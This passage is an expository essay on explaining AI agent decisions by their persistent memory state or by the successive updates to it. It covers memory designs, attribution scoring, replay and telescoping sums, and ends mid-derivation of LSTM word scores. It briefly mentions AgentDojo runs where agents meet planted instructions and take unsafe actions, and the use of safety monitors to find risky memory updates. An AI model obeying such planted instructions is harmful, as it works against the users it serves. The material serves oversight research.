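# Explaining agent decisions by changes to persistent state or by its contents

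## What counts as an agent's persistent state, and what counts as a change to it?

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, and observes the result. Some agents finish in a minute, while others work for hours or weeks across many separate sessions. The model itself retains nothing between calls, so any information about earlier steps has to be supplied to it each time, for example from the conversation so far, a file of notes or a database of past cases. An agent's persistent state is everything it carries from one step to the next that can affect later actions. An update is one change to that state, whether an addition, an edit, a deletion or a full rewrite.

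People who build or supervise agents often need to know why an agent acted as it did. They can examine what its persistent state contained when it acted, or the changes that produced those contents. Either way, they first have to decide what belongs to the state and what counts as one change.

### The agent loop

At every step an agent observes something, reads its state, acts and updates the state. In symbols:

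sₜ = U(sₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ ∼ π(sₜ, oₜ)

Here t is the step number, and oₜ is the observation at that step, such as a user's message or a tool's output. The update rule U combines the previous state, sₜ₋₁, with oₜ to give the current state, sₜ. The policy π is the language model together with the program around it. It assigns a probability to each possible action given the state and observation. The sign ∼ means that the action taken, aₜ, is drawn at random according to those probabilities, so the same state and observation can lead to different actions on different runs.

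The order of the two lines is a convention. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) puts the update after the action and lets it depend on the action and the environment's feedback. If oₜ includes the agent's previous action and its result, the two versions describe the same loop. Du stresses that U is "not a simple append operation", since a good one also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes. The agent's decisions determine what it writes, which then shapes its later decisions, so one bad write can do damage for many steps.

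Researchers disagree about how much to include in s. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an agent by its goal, policy generator, memory and interface to the environment, and separates short-lived working state from memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also excludes the text in front of the model during a single call, because it vanishes afterwards. It otherwise defines persistent state broadly, including permissions, stored credentials, lists of open tasks, conditions that trigger an action, and outside commitments such as a half-completed purchase, so long as these remain linked to the agent's records. The definition used here also includes a transcript that disappears at the end of a session, because it carries information between steps while it lasts. Like the definition in *Always-On Agents*, it requires that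 state be able to influence a later action, which excludes a note that the agent writes but never reads.

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay constant while an agent works, so they belong to π. If an agent adjusts its own weights while it works, they belong to s instead.

### Five kinds of store, and the files outside

The simplest store is a transcript, which holds every message, tool call and result in order. A scratchpad, the text a model writes for its own later use, including its written reasoning, works the same way. U adds new text at the end and leaves the rest unchanged, so the store is also a record of its own changes. But Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results once a conversation passes a certain length, so the model then acts on a transcript with those results missing.

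One way to handle a transcript that outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is to summarize it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns of the conversation. When the conversation grows long again, Claude writes a new summary, whose lines need not correspond to any in the old one. Du describes what can go wrong after several rounds. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive the first summary but be missing from the third, even though no step in the agent's history deleted it. OpenAI encrypts its equivalent, and its documentation describes the result as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A developer can still run the agent with and without the encrypted item and compare the results, but cannot read what it contains.

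A memory bank is an external store of separate entries, some of which the agent retrieves at each step. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, list the operations that change one: store, update, summarise, link, evict and delete. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, built a bank at Meta that changes only through four such operations. A separate memory agent reads the recent history of the agent doing the work and returns a list of calls: update a private status field, save a fact, save a record of an attempt and its outcome, or delete an entry. The system carries out the calls in order, and if there are none the bank stays as it was. In *FlowState* (2026), the acting agent itself proposes changes to its state. Each of its model calls proposes an explicit change, called a "state delta", along with a decision about what to do next. Updates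 in designs like these can be inspected directly, whereas changes to a rewritten summary have to be reconstructed by comparing the old and new texts.

Two more stores are part of the model's computation. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps a key-value cache of internal vectors for each earlier token (a word or piece of a word), which it reads when it produces the next one. The cache normally grows with every token. A recurrent network instead keeps a hidden state, a fixed-size block of numbers that it recomputes at every token, so earlier contents survive only to the extent that this computation preserves them. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) counts caches and internal states as memory, alongside text stores outside the model.

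An agent's persistent state can also include the files in its workspace. In *InfiAgent* (2026), these files are the whole of the persistent state. They include plans, datasets, summaries and code, and they are the authoritative record of the task. The state changes when a file is created, modified or deleted, and at each step the agent inspects the files to rebuild a short working context. In a shared workspace, unlike a private scratchpad, a colleague or another program can edit files between the agent's steps, so the state can change without any action by the agent.

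### Write operations in a working product

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes the individual commands that read and update an agent's memory. Claude requests file operations in a directory of memory files, and the developer's application carries them out. The `view` command only reads memory, while the others change it: `create` makes a file, `str_replace` swaps one piece of text for another, `insert` adds text at a given line, `delete` removes a file or directory, and `rename` moves one. In the documentation's example, `str_replace` changes "Favorite color: blue" to "Favorite color: green" in a file of preferences, which leaves no record of the old value in that file.

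Anthropic also hosts memory for agents, and there the earlier value is easier to recover. *Using agent memory* describes a memory store that appears to the agent as a directory of text documents, with each change to a document saved as a separate version that later edits leave untouched. According to *Memory Versions*, each version records whether the document was created, modified or deleted, and which agent session, human user or other program made the change. The agent's actions can therefore be explained from either the current contents or the change history.

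Even so, the log reflects particular choices about what counts as one change. Renaming a document counts as a modification, even though its text stays the same. Saving a document without altering it adds no version. Correcting one digit and rewriting the whole document each appear as a single modification, and since each version contains the full text, a reader has to compare two versions to see how much changed. Older changes may also be missing, because Anthropic promises to keep versions for 30 days, and longer only for the recent versions of documents still in use. Another feature merges scattered notes into a new store, and the documentation suggests archiving or deleting the old one afterward. Versions belong to their store, so deleting the old store also deletes the record of the edits behind the merged notes.

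The session's event log records the agent's reads as ordinary tool calls, while the versions do not include them. Someone who wants to know what information the agent had when it acted needs both records.

### Two explanations of one decision

Suppose an agent directs deliveries for a courier firm and keeps a small memory with a field for the weather. At three in the afternoon it tells a driver to leave a parcel in the customer's garage, though earlier that day it had told drivers to leave parcels on the porch.

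A state-based explanation attributes a decision to what the state contains when the agent acts. For example, the agent picks a covered place because the weather field in its memory reads "heavy rain". An update-based explanation attributes the decision to the changes that produced the state, such as the field going from "dry" to "heavy rain" at two o'clock.

Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions. A customer who finds the parcel in the garage wants to know why the agent took this action in this state. A dispatcher who notices that porch deliveries stopped in the middle of the afternoon wants to know why the action differs from before. In some cases, only one of the explanations is useful. If it has rained since Monday and the field has not changed since then, the rain still explains why the agent chose the garage, but no update from today does. Or suppose the field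 went from "light rain" to "heavy rain" at two o'clock, and the agent uses the garage in either case. The update made no difference to the decision, though someone who looked only at the timestamps would blame it because it came an hour earlier.

### Attribution, baseline, leave-one-out and replay

Attribution is one of the standard tools needed to turn either kind of explanation into a measurement. It divides responsibility for an output among candidate causes, usually as numbers. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents by listing everything that came before an action, such as instructions, tool results and retrieved memories, and scoring each item's contribution.

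Every such score compares what happened with a baseline, which is a reference input or state. For the parcel, the baseline could be a memory whose weather field reads "dry" or one with no weather field. These can give different results, because an agent with no weather entry might look up the forecast and choose the garage anyway. The baseline could also be the memory as it was an hour ago, in which case the comparison is about the effect of the updates made since then.

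Leave-one-out scores an item by how much the output changes when that item alone is removed. If the agent chooses the garage with probability 0.9 when the weather entry is present and 0.2 when it is absent, the entry's score is 0.7. Chen and colleagues make the same comparison using logarithms of probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the action. The method is known to miss the influence of information that appears in more than one item. If two entries both report the rain, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the probability stays at 0.9 and both entries score zero.

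Replay means running the agent again from a saved point, with or without an alteration. LangChain's *Use time-travel* describes how to do this in LangGraph, a framework for building agents that saves checkpoints of the state as it runs. Its example program picks a topic, "socks in the dryer", and then writes a joke about it. A developer can return to the checkpoint between these steps and rerun the second, either with the same topic or after changing it to "chickens", which produces a different joke. According to the documentation, calls to the model and to outside services are made again and may return different results. One altered run is therefore weak evidence of what the alteration did, and it is more careful to repeat both the altered and unaltered runs many times and compare how often each action occurs. Restoring the checkpoint also does not undo changes to the outside world, so a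 parcel may already be in the garage when the second run starts.

Chen and colleagues also tested how much the choice of method matters. In a transcript that only grows, each item is also an update, so one can score the same items in two ways. Leave-one-out removes each item from the finished transcript. The step-by-step method, which is the basis of telescoping attribution, reveals the items in order and records how the probability of the action changes. They tried both on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which tool-using agents encounter planted instructions. In 409 runs where the agent did what the user wanted, the step-by-step method ranked the annotated main cause first 62% of the time, compared with 37% for leave-one-out. In 231 runs that ended in an unsafe action, the step-by-step method did so 35% of the time, compared with 60% for leave-one-out. The gap is large in both directions, although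 these figures measure agreement with labels that a language model assigned with human review, and that allow only one main cause per run.

### The whole store or only what the agent retrieved

"The state" is ambiguous for any agent with a memory bank, because it could mean the whole store or only the part retrieved. Jiang and colleagues write the whole store at step t as Mₜ and the retrieved part as rₜ. The agent forms a query from its current situation, a search returns the entries that best match it (ten, in their own experiments), and the model sees only those entries when it acts.

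Suppose the courier's memory bank also holds a note from March saying that the customer's dog sleeps in the garage, so nothing should be left there, but the search does not return it. An explanation drawn from rₜ mentions only the rain. One drawn from Mₜ can add that the agent had stored the warning and failed to retrieve it, which is probably what the customer most wants to hear about. Leave-one-out will not detect this failure, because deleting an entry the agent never saw normally changes nothing, but replaying the decision with the note in the model's context would.

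The choice also affects the scores of retrieved entries. Deleting one of the ten retrieved entries from the model's input leaves nine, while deleting it from the store and rerunning the search replaces it with the eleventh-best match. The same entry can therefore receive two different scores.

Information that an agent retrieves does not always influence its decisions. Wu and colleagues describe agents that identify a requirement early in a task and later violate it, sometimes while the requirement is still in the context window. They had a memory agent decide at regular intervals whether to add a short reminder to the acting agent's next call. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, this raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 37.6% to 45.9%, and selective reminders worked better than exposing the memory bank to the acting agent. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote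 the reminders, which may account for part of the gain. When Opus 4.6 played both roles, the success rate rose by 2.4 percentage points.

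## When is the current state enough to explain a decision?

Suppose the courier firm runs two copies of its delivery agent. In one, the weather field in memory read "dry" until two o'clock, when the agent looked up the forecast and changed it to "heavy rain". In the other, the field has read "heavy rain" since Monday. By three o'clock the two memories hold the same text, and a driver sends each agent the same question. The agents are equally likely to choose the garage, because past events can affect the model's choice only through its memory.

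This is the strongest argument for explaining decisions by the state, and it follows directly from the agent loop. The agent draws its action from π(sₜ, oₜ), and earlier steps do not appear in that expression. If h stands for everything that happened before the current step, then

P(aₜ | h, sₜ, oₜ) = P(aₜ | sₜ, oₜ)

An agent's history affects its action only through the state, so someone who knows the state and the observation can't predict the action any better by also learning the history. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic, meaning it keeps all the information in the data about the quantity of interest.

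### Three conditions and a test

The argument holds only if the state is complete. If a developer calls the memory file "the state" but the model also receives a transcript of the morning's messages, two agents with identical files can behave differently. The model's weights must also be the same in both cases, which rules out an agent that trained on its morning's work. The observation must match in every detail the model receives, including the time on the driver's message. Even then, the two agents have the same probability of taking each action but may still act differently.

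Including the whole transcript is an easy way to make the state complete, but then two different histories never end in the same state, so the argument is of little use, though still true. The argument matters most for agents whose state is much smaller than their history.

A developer can test the conditions by taking two runs with different pasts, copying the state of one into the other, giving both the same observation, and running each many times. If the actions differ by more than chance, something outside the recorded state is carrying information from the past. If the developer has replaced everything that persists, the model receives identical input and the test cannot fail, so the test checks whether the developer's list of what the state includes is complete. Passing once is limited evidence, because a forgotten cache or log might affect only other decisions.

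### Agents that act on a summary alone

Some designs meet the completeness condition on purpose, mainly to save memory. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) has agents act on a written summary of what they have learned, called a belief state. Each step uses two calls to the model. The first call receives the old belief, the last action and the resulting observation, and writes a new belief. The second receives only the task instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action. The latest observation can therefore affect the action only if the first call writes something about it in the new belief.

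Lidayan and colleagues compared a model acting on its written belief alone with the same model given its full history, in five settings that included Wordle, Mastermind and a simulated customer-service desk. Acting on the belief alone usually hurt performance, with success rates falling by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that wrote beliefs and kept the history generally did better than those with only the beliefs, which suggests that the beliefs left out useful information. The researchers read the beliefs and found omissions, invented memories of past turns, and mistakes in reasoning, such as assuming that a secret code could not repeat a character. Each error passed into later beliefs. A model could correct itself if a new observation contradicted the error, but by then it had wasted turns.

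These losses concern whether a written belief is enough for making good decisions, so they don't count against using it to explain decisions. Lidayan and colleagues cite a classical 1965 result by the control theorist Karl Åström, which shows that an exact probability distribution over the hidden facts is enough for making the best possible decisions. A written belief is rarely that good, but it is still enough to predict what the agent will do, because the second call sees nothing else about the past. An agent that wrongly believes the code has no repeated digits will guess accordingly, and the belief explains the guess. However, the belief may not reveal that it is wrong, since the feedback that the agent misread is no longer there.

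Lidayan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write better beliefs. In a three-character code-breaking game, a grader used the full history to determine which characters were still possible in each position, and rewarded the model only if its belief matched. This directly checks whether the belief keeps what matters for that game. The trained model made 9.0 wrong guesses per game on average, compared with 10.8 when it trained without the grader and 9.7 for a model trained with the full history. A programming task has no exact answer key for beliefs, so there they rewarded beliefs from which the model could reconstruct the latest observation. The agent's code then passed 47.9% of tests, up from 45.5% but still below the full-history agent's 51.9%.

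*SKILL.state* (Badhe, Tiwari and Chung, 2026) replaces the conversation with a set of named fields. At each step the model sees fixed instructions, the current fields and the latest observation. It reasons in writing, proposes changes to the fields and picks an action. The surrounding program checks and applies the changes, then discards the reasoning. In one simulated warehouse example, a customer orders item 12, the state lists that item on shelf 42, and the agent ships it from there. Anyone with the state and the order can see why the agent chose that shelf.

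Here the compact state did better than the history. After 200 warehouse steps with Gemini 3 Flash, the agent with only the compact state scored 0.94, compared with 0.74 for an agent that kept its whole transcript and 0.88 for one that had both a transcript and a state block. The compact-state agent used about 122,000 tokens, while the agent with both used 5 million. It also led on two public benchmarks. On one, a set of computer-security puzzles, it solved 54.2%, compared with 46.4% for the best alternative.

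The most likely reason for the difference from ABBEL is that people chose the fields in advance for each domain. A warehouse with 500 shelves has an obvious complete description, whereas a Mastermind player has to work out what the evidence implies. A model still has to maintain the fields, even when they are good. The open-weight model Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.42 after 100 warehouse steps, and 68% of its errors came from overwriting or dropping entries it still needed.

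Another of their experiments shows why completeness matters. They changed the warehouse without telling the agent, for example by moving an item, and then sent an alert. In three of four scenarios, agents with a history took five to eight steps to recover, while the agent with only the structured state adjusted at once. In the fourth, a cancelled order, every agent failed. Badhe and colleagues attribute the delay to outdated facts in the transcript that outweighed the new observation. One of the slow agents also had a block of structured state. If they are right, an explanation based on that block alone would have left out the old messages that were influencing the agent.

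Badhe and colleagues also list cases where their assumption fails. The fields a task needs may not be known in advance. An observation the agent didn't record may turn out to matter later. Some tasks are about the history itself, such as "explaining past actions". A design that keeps only the latest state cannot support even a state-based explanation of a past decision unless someone saved a copy of the state from that time.

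### Finding which contents mattered

A complete state may contain hundreds of entries, most of them irrelevant to the decision. The usual way to find the ones that mattered is leave-one-out scoring over the entries the agent retrieved. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, compared a version called TRACE-CF with a much cheaper score, the share of the different words in a memory that also appear in the answer:

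τᵢ = |words in answer ∩ words in memory i| / |words in memory i|

The test used 1,905 questions about ten long conversations, with labels showing which memories held the evidence for each answer. For each question, Anand and colleagues averaged the scores of the five retrieved memories. The correlation between this average and successful retrieval of the evidence was 0.493 for TRACE-CF and 0.447 for word overlap. The difference is statistically significant but small, and TRACE-CF took a median of 67.0 milliseconds, ten times as long as word overlap (6.7 milliseconds). The paper's main system uses word overlap.

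Because of the averaging, this test measures only whether high scores go with a successful search, and a method could do well on it while crediting the wrong memory among the five. Word overlap also never tests whether the model used a memory, a problem the correlation does not capture. If the model already knew that the customer has a garage, a note mentioning the garage would score well without affecting anything. Leave-one-out does test for an effect, but it can miss one when two entries contain the same information.

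MEMOIR also shows that a state can include more than the text of its memories. The system raises a memory's importance score when that memory seems to have supported an answer, and it gives a bonus to memories it has rarely retrieved. Two stores with identical text but different histories of use can therefore return different memories for the same question. The current state is still enough to explain the decision, but only if sₜ includes the importance scores and retrieval counts.

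Neither score covers entries that the search never returned, like the courier's note about the dog. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, analyse this problem with a causal diagram. In their diagram, a change to memory affects later answers only through the memory it produces, and that memory affects an answer only through what the agent retrieves. The first part is the argument from state in causal form. For a question q and a stored memory m, they write the memory's usefulness as

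U(m | q) = P(m is retrieved | q) × U_R(m | q)

where U_R is how much the expected result improves when m is in the model's context. If the search never returns m, the first factor is zero and so is the product, however useful m would have been. Its score is then the same as that of a useless memory. For explaining the action that occurred, zero is the right score, because the dog note had no effect. It is misleading for someone deciding whether to keep the note or fix the search.

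Stored memories often don't reach the model. Behnam and Wang found that the search never returned 54% of the memories a question required on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, and 67% on LoCoMo, the conversations that Anand and colleagues used. When they removed memories from the store at random, the model's context stayed the same 52% of the time.

Their remedy is to intervene on retrieval by filling some of the six places in the model's context with memories drawn at random from a pool, with known probabilities, and the rest by the usual search. A memory's score is the average result when it appears minus the average when it does not. On LongMemEval, this raised the chance that a required memory outscored an unneeded one from 0.54, which is close to chance, to 0.66. The gain came almost entirely from memories that the usual search rarely or never found. The two methods did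 equally well on memories that the usual search returned at least 80% of the time.

Behnam and Wang built the pool to include the relevant memories. They also tried three practical rules for choosing a pool without knowing which memories were relevant, and all three missed nearly all of the relevant ones. Their method can therefore measure the effect of a suspected memory, but finding which memories to suspect is still a problem.

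A memory's usefulness also depended heavily on the question. On LoCoMo, scores computed for one question at a time separated required from unneeded memories with a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for scores pooled across questions. No way of combining scores from past questions predicted much about new ones. Usefulness depended on the other retrieved memories too. On LongMemEval, accuracy was only about 20% until the search returned every required memory, when it rose to 73%. So a state-based score describes an entry's part in one decision, alongside particular other entries, rather than a fixed property of the entry.

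### What the state leaves unexplained

The argument from state shows that history adds nothing to a prediction of the action once the state is known, but history can still affect the action by changing the state. In the first copy of the courier's agent, the forecast at two o'clock caused the new entry, and the entry caused the choice of the garage. If a driver who dislikes porch deliveries had instead typed "heavy rain" into the field on a sunny day, the memory at three o'clock would be the same, and so would the agent's behaviour and the state-based explanation of it. But a manager who asked why the memory contained a false report would need to know about the driver.

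Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes, which set off a behaviour, from structuring causes, which are why the trigger produces that kind of behaviour. When someone moves a computer mouse, the movement is the triggering cause of the cursor's motion, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. Dretske argues from this that what an animal's internal states represent can help explain its behaviour even though biological events trigger it, so a full account of the trigger leaves room for another explanation.

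For the courier, the driver's question is the trigger, but the structuring cause is less clear. In the mouse example, the structuring causes are conditions that hold when the mouse moves, so the weather entry and the model's weights would both count. But in another of Dretske's examples, a thermostat turns on the heating when the temperature drops, and the structuring cause is whatever caused the thermostat to work that way. On that reading, the courier's structuring cause is the update at two o'clock. The distinction shows that naming the trigger is not enough, but it does not settle whether the rest of the explanation should cite the state or the update.

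Whether an update or the current state better explains a decision can depend on the exact question. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton notes that we usually explain a fire by the spark and not by the oxygen, though both are causes. Lipton thinks standing conditions can still explain, because an explanation depends on who is asking. A farmer in India may explain a famine by the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization cites the government's failure to store enough food. The farmer is asking why there is a famine this year and not in other years, while the official is asking why there is one in India and not in other countries.

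Lipton calls such questions contrastive because they ask why one thing happened rather than another, the foil. He proposes answering them by finding a cause that is present in the case where the effect occurred and has nothing corresponding to it in the foil. Suppose two of the firm's agents both have "heavy rain" in memory, but one chooses the garage and the other the porch. The rain entry does not explain this contrast, even if leave-one-out gives it a high score for the agent that chose the garage. A note that the first customer has a garage might explain it, if the second agent has no such note.

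Lipton prefers this to David Lewis's account, under which we should cite a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the foil. The first agent's rain entry would pass Lewis's test because it plays no part in the other agent's decisions. Lipton objects that the test is too easy to pass when the two events are independent, since hardly any cause of one would have been a cause of the other.

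The contrast in a question also helps show whether the current state is enough to answer it. A customer who asks why the agent chose the garage rather than the porch can get an answer from the current memory and a replay in which the weather field reads "dry". A dispatcher who asks why the agent chose the garage this afternoon but the porch this morning needs the states from both times. Comparing them shows that the weather field differs, and saved copies are enough even if nobody logged the update. When the manager asks why the field reads "heavy rain" rather than "dry", the answer has to describe the update and what led to it, which a copy of the memory can't show unless it also records where the entry came from.

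The argument from state therefore shows that a complete state is enough to predict an action and to explain why the agent took it rather than another action available at that moment. A complete state is not enough to answer every "why" question. The argument also supports few conclusions about an incomplete state, and some experiments have found agents acting against what their notes contain.

Lipton describes an ideal experiment that would compare a case with itself in a possible world where the effect did not occur, but he says we must settle for a similar real case. With agents, replay comes much closer to the ideal, since a developer can restore the agent's state and alter a single field. But the developer has to choose which field to alter, and Lipton leaves open how to explain a contrast when there are several differences, some working together and others against each other. An agent's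 memory may go through dozens of updates between a morning's porch delivery and an afternoon's garage delivery, so a dispatcher should expect to find several differences.

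## How can a decision be divided among successive state changes?

Suppose the courier agent's memory was updated twelve times between its porch delivery in the morning and its garage delivery in the afternoon, and the firm saved a copy after each update. The dispatcher can ask the agent the afternoon driver's question with each saved memory, starting with the morning's, and record how likely the agent is to choose the garage. If the probability stays at 0.1 through the first six updates and jumps to 0.9 at the seventh, the dispatcher knows which update to read. More often, several updates will each change the probability a little, and the dispatcher needs a rule for dividing the total change among them. The simplest rule is telescoping attribution, which scores each update by the change in probability from just before it to just after it.

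### The telescoping identity

Let s₀ be the state before the first update, let sₙ be the state after the last of n updates, and let f be any measure that turns a state into a number. The share of update t is

dₜ = f(sₜ) − f(sₜ₋₁)

With three updates, the shares add up to

[f(s₁) − f(s₀)] + [f(s₂) − f(s₁)] + [f(s₃) − f(s₂)] = f(s₃) − f(s₀)

because f(s₁) and f(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same cancellation happens with any number of updates, so

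d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ = f(sₙ) − f(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum, which requires only that each update start from the state the previous one left. Deletions and full rewrites therefore get shares in the same way as additions, and an update that makes the action less likely gets a negative share.

To explain an action, the obvious choice of f is the probability that the agent takes it with the observation held fixed, f(s) = P(a | s, o). The value at s₀ is then the probability that the agent would have chosen the garage if it had received the three o'clock question with its morning memory. If f is instead the logarithm of this probability, the shares measure how many times more likely each update made the action. If f is a prediction of how well the task will turn out, the shares show which updates improved the agent's prospects. A safety team could use a monitor's estimate of the risk that the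 agent will do something harmful to find the updates at which the risk rose.

The share of a group of consecutive updates is the sum of their separate shares, and it depends only on the states before and after the group. A dispatcher with hundreds of updates can therefore compare the memory hour by hour, then look more closely at the hours in which the probability changed. However, two large changes in opposite directions within the same hour can cancel and look like no change.

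### A refund and two notes

Suppose a shop's support agent starts with no notes about a customer in its memory. Note A records that the customer is a long-standing member, and note B records that the parcel arrived damaged. When the customer writes in, the agent issues a refund with probability 0.05 if it has neither note, 0.10 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.80 with both.

If the agent wrote A and then B, the probability rose from 0.05 to 0.10 and then to 0.80. Telescoping gives A a share of 0.05 and B a share of 0.70, which add up to the total change of 0.75. Leave-one-out removes each entry separately from the final memory. Removing A lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, and removing B lowers it to 0.10.

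| Method | Note A | Note B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescoping, with A written first | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.30 |

The leave-one-out scores add up to more than the total change because they count the notes' joint effect twice. A alone adds 0.05 and B alone adds 0.15, but the remaining 0.55 appears only when the agent has both notes, so leave-one-out includes it in each note's score. Telescoping counts it once and assigns all of it to whichever note came later. To avoid this dependence on order, some methods average the shares over every possible order. The two methods give B the same score because B was written last, and undoing a final update that only added an item is the same as removing that item.

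A's share of 0.05 means only that membership hardly mattered until the agent also knew about the damage. The leave-one-out score of 0.60 is more useful to someone deciding whether to delete the note, because the refund would probably not have happened without the note.

Each change's share also depends on the choice of f. Note A doubled the probability of a refund, and note B then multiplied it by eight, a total factor of sixteen. A accounts for a quarter of the change on a logarithmic scale (log 2 is a quarter of log 16), but only about 7% on the ordinary scale. Both divisions are correct, so a report that a note "caused 25% of the decision" means little unless it also names the measure.

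Now suppose that both notes record the damage, and either one alone raises the probability of a refund from 0.05 to 0.80. Telescoping gives 0.75 to the note the agent wrote first and nothing to the other. Leave-one-out gives nothing to either, for the same reason that it missed the courier's two rain entries. Telescoping correctly identifies when the agent's behaviour changed, but a manager who sees the scores and deletes only the first note will leave the probability of a refund at 0.80.

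Telescoping can also score a deletion from memory. Suppose the memory held an instruction to ask a manager before refunding more than $100, and a summary written on Tuesday left it out. If the probability of a large refund rose from 0.10 to 0.60 at that point, Tuesday's summary gets a share of 0.50. Leave-one-out on Wednesday's memory can score only the entries that are still there, so it misses the omission, which is the cause an overseer would want to know about.

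Telescoping, however, leaves out an update's influence on later updates. Perhaps the agent looked into the parcel's condition only because it had read in note A that the customer was a long-standing member. Without A, it would never have written B, and the probability of a refund would have stayed at 0.05. Telescoping still gives A only 0.05, because it measures how each update changed f, not what led the agent to make the next update. To measure A's full influence, a developer would have to replay the run from just before the agent wrote A, with the note blocked.

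Measurement error is also a practical problem. If the developer estimates each probability from 100 replays, the standard error of A's share is about 0.04, nearly as large as the share itself. The shares still add up exactly, because the cancellation works even when the values of f are wrong. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual shares are accurate.

Both methods need about one measurement per item. *AttriBoT* (2024), which develops faster approximations to leave-one-out for text in a model's context, notes that people often consider the exact version impractical because the model must reprocess the context for each piece of text removed. Telescoping can require less computation when the state is a transcript that only grows, because each state begins with the whole of the previous one. The model can then reuse its key-value cache and rescore only the action at each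 point. This advantage largely disappears when an agent rewrites its memory.

### Differences between predictions in reinforcement learning

Researchers worked out this kind of attribution for training agents before they applied it to explaining them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and the reward often comes long after the action that earned it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, addressed the delay by training a second network to predict the return, the total reward of an episode, at every step. They then gave each step a new reward equal to the change in the prediction. If F(xₜ) is the prediction after the first t steps, the new reward is

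hₜ = F(xₜ) − F(xₜ₋₁)

The paper describes the sum of such differences as a "telescope sum". The new rewards add up to the same total as the old ones, so the best way to act remains the same, but the agent learns that an action is useful as soon as it takes it. With perfect predictions, no step has any expected reward still to come, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone.

In one of Arjona-Medina and colleagues' test tasks, an agent on a grid can walk to a bomb and try to defuse it. If it visits the bomb, it has a 0.5 probability of receiving a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode. Otherwise, it cannot receive that reward. A perfect predictor would value this final reward at 500 from the moment the agent reaches the bomb, so the steps that took it there get the credit, and the steps it spends running away afterwards get none. Because the agent actually receives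 either 1,000 or nothing, the final reward differs from the prediction by plus or minus 500. This difference is due to chance, and the researchers put it into a separate correction after the last step.

The shop's refund has a similar remainder. The two notes raised the probability of a refund from 0.05 to 0.80. No update explains the last 0.20, because the agent then drew its action at random and happened to issue the refund. In RUDDER the remainder is harder to interpret because it also contains the predictor's mistakes, and the paper points out that nobody can tell those mistakes from the effects of chance.

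Prediction errors also distort the rewards for individual steps. If the prediction changes between two steps but the true expected return does not, a step is rewarded for a change that did not happen. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore preferred a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose hidden state changes little unless something worth storing happens. Consecutive predictions from an LSTM tend to share the same errors, which cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. An ordinary network that evaluates each state separately makes new errors each time. The same problem is likely when a language model scores the risk of successive versions of a memory.

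They also ran into a version of the conflict between states and changes. In many tasks, the final state records everything that matters for the reward. A network that receives the whole sequence can then predict the return from the last state alone, so the earlier actions that produced that state get no credit. The researchers call this problem "explaining away". To avoid it, they fed the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of the full states. For Atari games, they used the pixel-by-pixel change between consecutive frames, although they also included the current frame.

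PPO, a standard learning algorithm, learned faster on average with RUDDER than without it in 32 of 52 Atari games and more slowly in 20. It finished with a higher score in 29. RUDDER's advantage was clearest in games with long delays. In Bowling, where the score arrived only at the end of the episode, RUDDER moved the reward to the moments when the player steered the ball towards the pins. These results show that the differences were useful for learning. They are weaker evidence that each difference was correct, because the RUDDER paper includes a proof that even a poor redistribution of the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and it lists spurious rewards among the method's limitations. Other researchers have since used a similar idea to train agents to rewrite their own memories.

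### Credit when a change is made, or for what survives

A further question is how much credit an early word should get if it changes the hidden state a great deal but the network forgets most of that change as it processes later words. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, derived two scores that give the early word different amounts of credit.

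An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a block of numbers called the cell state. With some simplification of the notation, its update rule is

cₜ = kₜcₜ₋₁ + wₜ

where wₜ is the new content that the network writes at word t, and kₜ, the forget gate, is the fraction of the old content that it keeps. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for each number in the cell state. After the last word, the network computes a score for each class, such as "positive review", from the final cell state:

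f(cₙ) = W · (o × tanh(cₙ))

Here W holds the weights for the class, the gate o controls how much of each number passes to the output, and the function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The probability of the class is proportional to the exponential of f(cₙ).

The first of the two scores, which I will call the difference score, applies the telescoping identity directly.

 It holds the output gate o at its final value and measures how much f changes at each word:

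difference score of word t = exp[f(cₜ) − f(cₜ₋₁)]

The cell state starts at zero, where f is also zero, so multiplying the scores of all the words gives exactly exp[f(cₙ)]. A score above 1 favours the class, a score below 1 counts against it, and a score of 1 means the word made no difference.

Murdoch and Szlam found that this score flagged many irrelevant words, and they traced the problem to forgetting. Their alternative credits each word only with the part of its contribution that is still there at the end. Applying the update rule repeatedly gives

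cₙ = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ, where eₜ = kₙ × … × kₜ₊₁ × wₜ

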